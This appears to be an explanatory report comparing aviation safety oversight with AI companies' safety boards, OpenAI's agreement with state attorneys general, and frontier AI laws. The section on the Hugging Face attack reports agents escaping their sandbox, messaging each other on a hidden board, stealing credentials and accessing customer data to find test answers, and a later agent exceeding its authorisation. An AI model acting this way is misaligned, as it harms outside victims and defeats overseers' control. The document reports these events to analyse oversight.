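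The FAA also took back some of the authority it had delegated. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, and issued them itself. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft on alternating weeks. After eight months of data, the FAA concluded that production quality looked comparable whoever issued the certificates, and it returned the task to Boeing from 20 July 2026.

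The FAA and Boeing issued certificates in alternating weeks, so the agency could compare the two directly. This gave it much better evidence than a company's promise to reform. The comparison was limited because everyone at the factory presumably knew whose week it was. Boeing's staff may also face more pressure now that the FAA no longer issues half the certificates. The agency plans to keep inspecting production and monitoring the company's safety culture.

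### Investigators who can demand only a reply

The NTSB investigates accidents but cannot order changes. When it sends a recommendation to the Transportation Secretary, whose department includes the FAA, the Secretary must reply within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. Boeing and the airlines have no general duty to reply. The Energy Secretary has a similar duty to answer the nuclear weapons safety board.

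Safety recommendations can take years to become rules. A fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in July 1996, killing 230 people, and that December the NTSB recommended that the FAA require less flammable tanks. The FAA issued its rule in 2008. Part of the delay came from uncertainty over whether a practical system would be light and cheap enough, which is a fair question for a regulator to examine, but aircraft with the older tanks kept flying during those years.

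The NTSB's independence is still valuable because the agency does not certify aircraft and can criticise those who do. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the NTSB blamed the 2024 blowout on lapses in Boeing's manufacturing and safety oversight, combined with ineffective FAA inspections and audits. If the FAA had run the inquiry, it would have had an obvious reason to leave out the criticism of its own work.

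### Directors who had no system for hearing about safety

Boeing's stockholders also sued its directors. Delaware courts usually defer to boards, but directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's central risks, or if they consciously ignore the system's warnings. Such claims rarely survive a motion to dismiss.

In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn, a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, let the claim against Boeing's directors proceed. According to the complaint, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss the subject regularly, and had no procedure requiring managers to bring it serious safety concerns. The complaint also alleged that directors treated the first crash largely as a publicity problem. Zurn had to accept well-pleaded allegations as true at that stage, so she did not decide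 whether the directors were liable. She dismissed the claims against the company's officers.

The parties soon settled. The directors' insurers agreed to pay the $237.5 million settlement to Boeing, because stockholders had sued on the company's behalf. Boeing also promised to add a director with aviation safety experience and to appoint an ombudsperson to whom the delegated engineers could take concerns. A court dismissed a separate stockholder suit against Boeing executives, according to Corry (2026), in *Boeing pays $3.1m FAA fine over safety violations*.

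The ruling gives directors of an AI developer incorporated in Delaware a personal reason to make sure that a warning like the Friday memo can reach them. But a court would usually still defer to directors who read the memo, questioned the chief executive and approved the launch in good faith, even if the launch went badly.

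## AI companies create safety bodies whose powers they can revise, 2014–2026

Safety boards and committees at AI companies mostly get their powers from contracts, corporate charters and internal policies, which the companies can revise. Boeing, by contrast, cannot rewrite the rules that give its delegated engineers their authority, because those rules come from Congress and the FAA. On paper, some of the AI companies' safety bodies could delay a launch, and one could dismiss the chief executive. Since 2014, AI companies have dissolved some of these bodies, and former staff have accused companies of bypassing others.

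### DeepMind asks for independence

When Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in January 2014, the founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the sale. A contract is firmer than a company policy because neither side can lawfully change it alone. But the companies never named the board's members or published its terms, so outsiders could not tell what would trigger a review, whether the board could stop a project, or what would happen if Google ignored it.

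DeepMind's founders then spent years seeking legal independence from Google. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, they considered a structure used by non-profit organisations because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 and left a board staffed mostly by senior Google executives to review DeepMind's work.

DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before they sold the company. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and its parent company waived £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. A safety body that wants independence from its funder needs a written guarantee before it depends on the funder's money.

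### Google's council lasts nine days

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, who would meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it met.

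The council could only advise, so Google needed no procedure for overriding it. Its members had no fixed terms, and Google faced no penalty for closing it. Google closed it in response to its own staff, so the episode is poor evidence that the company wanted to silence critics. It does show that a body has little protection when it exists only because a company announced it, whereas only Congress can abolish the American nuclear regulator's expert committee.

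### A joint board and a disputed exemption

Microsoft and OpenAI gave their joint Deployment Safety Board a more definite role. Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that the two companies had established the board's processes in 2021 and had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or later deployment. Staff documented for the board how they had identified, measured and reduced a model's risks. The board reviewed several models, including GPT-4, and Microsoft then carried out its own safety review of each product.

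Microsoft's description of the joint board's review process includes no penalty for skipping a review and no rule for resolving disagreements between the two companies, although a shared board should be harder for either company to ignore.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for highly capable AI, described a possible evasion of board review in spring 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She testified that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). Microsoft had told Semafor in 2023 that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". That statement does not rule out a later trial with GPT-4, but it suggests how a company might describe such a trial as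 testing. A trigger for board review should therefore specify whether small public trials count as deployment.

The other account is from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the board. When she checked with the general counsel, Jason Kwon, his version differed from Altman's, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath that CEO Sam Altman* (2026). Futurism's *Under Oath* also reported her claim that Altman's statement was incorrect. If she is right, the chief executive could have avoided the review by reporting a legal opinion that nobody had given. Requiring a named lawyer to sign any exemption would have exposed the problem at once.

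Musk's lawyers argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, a former law dean and their paid expert witness, said a non-profit board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Piedmont Exedra reported that he was giving an opinion on facts he had been asked to assume.

This testimony may be biased, since Musk owns a competing AI company and Murati now runs another. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But the lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so the outcome does not establish who was right about the safety board.

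### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

The directors of OpenAI's non-profit parent had much more legal power than any advisory council. They controlled the company that built and sold the models, and could remove its chief executive without proving a specific danger. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Altman, a decision nobody had the formal power to overrule. They said he had not been consistently candid with them.

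More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Investors also pressed for his return. Many employees had a financial interest in the outcome because they were waiting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. By late Tuesday, OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back. Two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

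The directors had struggled to get information long before the dismissal. Toner said Altman had withheld information for years and that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter, according to Fortune (2024). She repeated the point about ChatGPT at trial, the Daily Journal reported. McCauley testified that the non-profit structure could resist investor pressure only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, and that the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and another of the four, had weighed his concerns about Altman for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

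Accounts differ on whether safety was the reason for the dismissal. Fortune (2025) linked it to concerns about Altman's leadership and his communication with the board, particularly about AI safety. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the events concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not worries about product safety or the pace of development. The firm found that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

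The dismissal was therefore an imperfect test of a safety power, but it shows that a legally valid decision can fail if the company cannot operate without the people who oppose it. The directors also used their most disruptive power. An order to delay one model for three weeks would have given employees far less reason to threaten to resign, but directors cannot issue such an order in time if they learn of launches on social media.

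Campbell told the court that she worried because the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience in safety. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

### The promised computing power

OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to keep control of AI systems more capable than people, depended on a promise of resources. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The pledge set no timetable and named no one who could enforce it. OpenAI was expanding so quickly that this amount would soon have been a much smaller share of its total computing power, so the promise should have become easier to keep.

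People familiar with the team's work told reporters that it never received that amount and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike said publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Later that year it dissolved the team Campbell belonged to and offered its members the chance to find other jobs in the company.

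Safety researchers who cannot run experiments may never find the evidence that would justify a delay. A radiation safety officer whose hospital withholds time or resources can complain to a regulator, but OpenAI's researchers could complain only to the managers who had refused their requests.

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, less than a month after Altman's return. It created the Safety Advisory Group to oversee risk assessments and maintain a fast-track process for emergencies. As in the later version, executives would make the decisions and the board could reverse them, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). A board committee set up in 2024 can also delay a release.

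OpenAI's original framework used a scorecard. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* explained in 2025 that OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing one only if it scored "high" or lower. These thresholds were clear, but the people assigning the scores worked for the company that wanted to release the models.

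Some OpenAI employees complained that the company had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into about a week. An OpenAI representative said in a newspaper report carried by the Sun Journal that the preparedness team had top executives' full support. The team had foreseen the tight schedule. In April, it agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already checked.

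The fallback was sensible, and other developers could copy it. It made a negative finding much less damaging to the company, which would still have had something to launch. But it would not have given staff more time to find problems, and management could have abandoned the plan as easily as it had agreed to it.

OpenAI changed the framework substantially in April 2025. The new version allows the company to lower its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

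### Anthropic's officer and its Trust

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. An executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, oversees it, and the officer's duties under the May 2025 version included "approving relevant model training or deployment decisions". In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) noted that the policy does not make clear whether the officer makes these decisions as a manager or checks the managers who do.

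The policy had the chief executive and the officer decide together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. An airline's dispatch release also needs two signatures, but the officer had no equivalent of the separate licence that makes a dispatcher answerable to a regulator. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, became the officer in October 2024. A co-founder is harder to intimidate than a junior employee but has a large personal interest in the company's success.

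Staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and Anthropic promised a procedure for taking complaints about the officer to directors. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are outsiders with no financial stake in the company, and they can elect a share of its directors that grows over time to a majority. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic consulted the trustees on changes to its rules and sent them each deployment decision, with the safeguards report, before going ahead. The trustees could not veto a release. Their main power was to elect directors who might block one, which is too slow to stop an imminent launch. A sufficiently large majority of stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

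### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make them adequately safe, whatever its competitors did. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February, removed that pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would consider a delay only if it judged that it had a significant lead over other developers and that the risk of catastrophe was serious. The policy relies more than before on published plans for improving safety and on regular risk reports, some of which go to outside reviewers.

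Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development, which could make the world less safe. Kaplan told *Time* magazine that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors raced ahead. The company also said that researchers had not developed the clear tests of danger that its original policy assumed, and that governments had been slow to act.

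This is a serious argument. If five companies can build the same dangerous model, a pause by one of them may delay the danger by only a few months, and that company would lose money and influence it could have used to improve safety elsewhere. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the promise. A pledge to stop is valuable mainly because it holds when stopping would mean losing money and influence, and Anthropic withdrew this one as those potential losses were growing.

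Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The new condition is also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic judges the size of its own lead. A nuclear operator can't justify running a reactor past a safety limit by arguing that its competitors would do the same.

Anthropic explained itself at length. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with xAI, Musk's AI company, which weakened its framework between February and August 2025 without a clear justification. For example, xAI had committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but the August version dropped that commitment. A public explanation lets critics and customers respond, but Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to agree.

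### How twelve frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom worked at the research non-profit SaferAI, produced the most detailed comparison of what developers promise. They assessed the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored three of the four subject areas, a second scored the fourth, governance, and two others then reviewed all the results. A score of 0 per cent meant a framework did not mention a practice, and vague wording such as "may consider" scored lower than a firm promise.

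The median company scored 18 per cent overall. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33 per cent. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Eight companies had no such officer, and only Anthropic described the post in detail, scoring 75 per cent.

OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90 per cent for oversight by a board-level risk committee, Anthropic scored 25 per cent, and the other nine companies scored 10 per cent or less. Seven companies, including OpenAI, scored zero for internal audit. Microsoft had the highest audit score, 50 per cent, because it said its ordinary audit arrangements covered its framework, though it did not say whether auditors would examine the AI risks themselves.

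Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how the company decides whether to proceed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the same twelve and for halting development in eight. Many developers have therefore set conditions for halting without appointing a senior person whose job is to insist that the company follows them.

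Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less in practice than its published framework describes. They cite xAI's release of Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had promised to share. Their benchmark is deliberately demanding, and other raters rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company that came third, write its framework.

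The scores are already partly out of date, because Anthropic's leading result is based on its policy of May 2025, whose commitments the company has since replaced. The low governance scores are still hard to excuse, because companies could appoint risk officers and set up audit departments, as banks do, without waiting for any scientific advance. A company that combined the best governance practices found among the twelve would score 75 per cent, compared with a median of 20 per cent.

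### The case for leaving it to companies

Companies can act before legislators understand a problem. Microsoft and OpenAI began their joint reviews in 2021, well before any law required them. A company can also correct a badly chosen threshold in weeks, while a mistake in a statute may last for years. But a company can weaken a good rule just as quickly, and Google created and dissolved its council in only nine days.

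A stronger argument for voluntary bodies is that the people who build a model usually understand it best, and some have used that knowledge cautiously. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 before it had established that the model required them. But staff would have the same expertise if a statute protected their decisions. Aircraft engineers and radiation officers have legal powers while working for companies and hospitals.

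Defenders also expect employees to be more candid when their reports will not reach a regulator or a hostile lawyer. That is plausible for junior researchers, and British banks do file defensive reports because they fear prosecution. At OpenAI, though, Murati, Toner and McCauley complained about a lack of candour at the top. The directors had not received a fuller account of what the company was doing, even though reports to them were private.

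At the trial, Altman argued that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Safety research does need expensive computers, but the superalignment team's experience suggests that raising the money does not ensure that safety staff receive their share.

Voluntary restraint can work when management shares the safety team's concern, as it did when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. It is harder for a safety body to act against management's wishes. Among these cases, only OpenAI's non-profit board did so openly, and its decision lasted less than five days.

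## Two attorneys general secure a power to halt OpenAI's releases, 2025–2026

From 2024, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could delay a model's release, but only because the company's board had given it that power. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the states' chief legal officers, got OpenAI to promise that the committee would keep the power, as one of the conditions for letting the company restructure. OpenAI cannot end its agreement with California without the attorney general's written consent, so the power is harder to change than an ordinary company policy.

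### Why OpenAI needed the states' agreement

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. Non-profit status made it hard to raise capital and pay employees in shares, as the Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett explained in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to put its business under a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. The non-profit would have run charitable projects but lost control of the business.

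A charity cannot freely give up its assets, and state attorneys general enforce this limit. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's non-profits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even if incorporated elsewhere. Either attorney general could have challenged the plan in court.

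Delaware's Kathy Jennings began her review in October 2024, and California's Rob Bonta ran his own investigation. OpenAI then agreed to leave the non-profit in control. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, acknowledged that discussions with the two states had changed the restructuring plan. Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced a Statement of No Objection the next day. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the restructuring.

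The attorneys general could bargain over safety because OpenAI held charitable assets and needed their cooperation. They would not have had the same opportunity with a developer that had always been an ordinary company.

### What the committee can do

The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) confirms that the committee can require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting a model's release, even when the model's test results fall within the company's risk thresholds. If the person who wrote the Friday memo persuaded the committee that a model was dangerous, the chief executive could not defeat the objection by citing the model's test results. The memorandum contains no procedure for management to overrule the committee.

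A separate contract between the non-profit and the company also gives the committee what the memorandum calls "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. An approval right is potentially stronger than a power to halt, because the company has to obtain consent before it acts.

But the right must be "consistent with current practice" as it stood before the restructuring, and outsiders do not know what that practice was. A board resolution of September 2024 sets out the committee's authority, but OpenAI has published neither the resolution nor the contract, so it is unclear whether the company needs approval for each training run, for each release, or only for its general safety procedures.

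The company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". In the Friday example, they could not treat waiting customers or a rival about to take the market as reasons to approve the launch.

However, the mission does not always favour delay. OpenAI has suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director who sincerely believed this could approve a risky launch without mentioning money. The duty applies directly only to directors and committee members, not to the managers and engineers who make most daily safety decisions.

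### Information, resources and notice

The committee's chair must sit on the non-profit's board but not the company's. The chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about safety. Toner described directors learning about ChatGPT's launch from social media, and these rights would have helped only if management had told the company's board. The chair may also never learn of a warning that stays with an engineering team, because the right to information covers only what the directors receive.

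The memorandum is stronger on resources. The company must give the non-profit, free of charge, the staff, research and model access it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the non-profit's board decides. The superalignment team had no such right when managers refused its requests for computing power.

OpenAI must tell Bonta's office in advance about any material change to the committee's authority. The memorandum does not specify how far in advance or require his consent. The non-profit must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a few larger changes, such as a change of control or a new mission for the company, and the attorney general can hire experts at the non-profit's expense to examine the proposal.

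Senior company executives must also be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a non-profit board committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission, and the company must publish a report on that progress at least once a year.

### Who could enforce the agreement

Either party to the California memorandum, the attorney general or the non-profit, can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum specifies no penalties, so if OpenAI broke a promise, Bonta would probably ask the court to order it to comply. His agreement not to object also depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information, so he might be able to reopen the matter if it had not.

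The company answers to the non-profit. If the company released a model after the committee had refused approval, the non-profit could sue for breach of their contract or remove the company's directors. It can also remove directors who put profit ahead of the mission on a safety question. These formal powers are serious, but almost the same people sit on both boards, so most of the non-profit's directors would be using them against themselves.

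Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's original plan, argues in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that a state attorney general could in principle step in if the committee let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. Proving the committee's reasons would be difficult, and the model would probably be in use long before the case ended.

Jennings secured largely the same commitments for Delaware, including the power to halt a release, the mission-only duty, the chair's access to information and notice of significant changes in governance. Her announcement mentions no penalty, but as the representative of the non-profit's beneficiaries she could sue its directors for neglecting their duties.

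OpenAI's safety staff cannot enforce any of this. The memorandum gives them no right to take a concern to the committee and no protection if they do. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report covered in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. OpenAI said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. Outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what was shared, but other employees could reasonably become more cautious about raising concerns.

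### Two requested delays

The best evidence that the committee has used its power comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), he testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's questions or requests for data before a final review had also caused delays on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back.

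When the states approved the restructuring, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The two delayed models weaken that criticism because they are some evidence of influence.

But Kolter testified that the committee "requested" the delays, and since the company agreed each time, nobody has seen what would happen if it refused. Neither OpenAI nor the committee has explained which models were involved, what was wrong with them, or how long the releases were delayed. His testimony would fit either a two-day wait for a missing test result or a two-month wait for better safeguards. The delays may also have happened before the states' agreement.

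### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, two months after Kolter testified, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain's reconstruction, which draws heavily on OpenAI's disclosures, shows that staff had several chances to stop the tests.

The trouble began in May, when models in training found a way onto the internet from their sandbox, a closed test environment. On 12 May, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began exchanging messages on an improvised board. A team noticed the messages that month but did not understand their significance.

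On 27 June the staff handling suspicious activity traced it to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI's repair happened to erase the message board. The company resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents soon found another way to communicate.

The following weekend, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and concluded that they were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's software for monitoring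 models' reasoning had not been running on these evaluations.

The decision of 27 June matters most, because by then staff had connected the suspicious activity to a particular test. They treated stopping as something they had to justify. Under a nuclear-style limit, any agent that reached the internet from a sealed environment would instead have triggered a shutdown, and restarting would have required permission. OpenAI also restarted only three days after its repair of 4 July, apparently before anyone had established what the agents had been doing.

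It is not publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about any of these warnings. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee the investigation of the attack, which is a sensible role but one that began after the damage was done.

### Did the committee's power cover testing?

The memorandum gives the committee oversight of "model development and deployment", so the committee's remit includes training and testing. The committee has the right to approve the company's safety and security actions within that remit. On a natural reading, it could have required OpenAI to repair the sandbox or switch on its monitoring before the tests resumed, since both are mitigation measures.

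It is less certain that the committee could have halted the tests altogether. The memorandum describes powers "up to and including" halting a release, and doesn't mention halting a training run or evaluation. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that halting a release is therefore the most the committee can do. The committee could reply that stopping an unsafe test is milder than stopping a product, and so within its power. The unpublished contract and board resolution may settle the question.

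The committee was probably limited more by what it knew than by its authority. Its part-time directors could not have intervened between 4 and 7 July unless someone had told them about the crash and explained why it might be serious. The memorandum does not require anyone to tell the committee when a model escapes its test environment.

### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI slowed its own work after the attack. In August 2026 it announced that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. The company required its strictest security for work on Astra and paused many training and evaluation jobs until they met the new standard. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

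OpenAI presented these pauses as its own decisions under its safety rules. It is unclear whether the committee asked for them, approved them or only heard about them. The company began releasing Astra in early September. *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet CNMO科技, reported that the committee had the final say over new releases, including Astra. If so, the committee allowed OpenAI to release a highly capable cyber model less than two months after the attack, and the public has not seen its reasons.

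Another agent got past its internet restrictions during training on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it was confident it had added enough safeguards. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

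The public reports attribute both decisions to OpenAI, so it is unclear whether management or the committee made them. If the committee ordered the September pause, its power extends to training, but if management made the decision, it can also reverse it, and the episode reveals little about what the committee could do against management's wishes.

OpenAI had not yet updated its written rules to account for these events. The company had promised to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached a critical level, because the existing version did not specify the safeguards such a model would need. In August it said it would revise the framework. As Not For Private Gain pointed out, the April 2025 version was still in force when OpenAI classified Astra as critical on 1 September. That version gives the committee oversight of leadership's decisions, but it does not reflect the committee's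 power to require mitigation measures or halt a release. A safety employee who relied on it could underestimate the committee's powers.

### A part-time committee with overlapping boards

Critics of the arrangement mostly accept that the committee's powers are substantial. Bartlett told CalMatters that the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for it. But the critics question whether its members have the time, staff and independence to use those powers.

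All the committee's members are part-time directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the non-profit employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired staff for its charitable grants. The non-profit may have oversight staff that OpenAI has not announced. But Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the non-profit as a "grantmaking organization". A committee without its own technical staff has to rely on the company to explain the results of its tests.

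In September 2026, nine of the non-profit's ten directors also sat on the company's board, with Kolter the only exception. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two directors appointed in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run the financial companies Nubank and BNY, which are both OpenAI customers. Such ties make it harder to be confident in a decision whose reasons are secret, though they do not prove that a director would put business before safety.

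The non-profit held about 26 per cent of the company after the restructuring, and will receive more shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this financial interest rewards speed when the public might need caution. Stockholders can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, but stockholders other than the non-profit cannot use this power to remove more than a third of the board in any 12-month period.

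OpenAI met one important commitment early. The memorandum gave it a year from the restructuring to appoint a second director who served only on the non-profit's board. On 9 September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, a former employee who helped develop a widely used method of training models from human feedback. He also joined the committee. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics of the deal, called this the bare minimum because nine of the eleven directors still served on both boards.

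Christiano brings the committee technical understanding as well as a separate seat. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress would soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. His views and technical understanding make him less likely to accept a reassuring summary from management. He also asked the public to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, which is difficult while the committee's decisions remain private.

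OpenAI's first annual report on its mission could supply some of the missing detail. The company had not published it by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain listed what the report should contain, including the committee's role before the attack and its reasons for delaying models. The memorandum requires only that the report show progress towards the mission, so OpenAI could comply without mentioning the committee.

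### California goes to court

The EyesOnOpenAI coalition of California non-profits had already urged Bonta to evaluate whether OpenAI's governance and compliance with the memorandum provided independent oversight, according to the Economic Security Project. After the attack, Bonta opened an investigation, and on 30 September his office served OpenAI with a subpoena.

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI and its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about its precautions. It also repeats, word for word, Christiano's warning about loss of control, which it attributes to current and former OpenAI employees.

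According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, Xinhua reported. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* noted that the higher number comes from the company's own reports and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The complaint, however, alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material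 and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to provide details of all the incidents. If that is accurate, the attorney general did not get what he needed to supervise the company, despite the memorandum's promise of regular meetings and timely information.

Bonta's two claims rest on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on a breach of the memorandum. Those laws apply to businesses that have never been charities, and they let him challenge how OpenAI trains and tests its models without first settling whether the committee's power extends that far.

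The suit seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, though it could count violations differently. Even several times that sum would matter little to a company that investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to surrender profits from unlawful practices, could cost it far more. The foundation is also a defendant, so the directors responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI now have to defend themselves alongside the company.

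## Laws hold AI developers to their own safety rules and bring in outside checkers, 2024–2026

When California sued OpenAI under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, it also had a law written specifically for frontier developers. Since January 2026, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest frontier developers to follow the safety rules they publish. It covers companies that have never been charities, so the state can obtain enforceable commitments without waiting for a restructuring. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. All three regulate the company but let it decide who inside has the final say over a release.

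### The bill that California's governor vetoed

SB 53 followed a more demanding bill, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required safety testing before release and held developers accountable for potential harm, according to The Hill's *Newsom signs new AI rules*. It would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. A safety lead who objected to a launch could have argued that the launch was illegal, even if company policy allowed it.

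SB 1047 would have required developers to put senior staff in charge of carrying out their safety protocols and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year. The senior staff would have monitored and reported on compliance, but the bill gave them no power of their own to refuse a launch.

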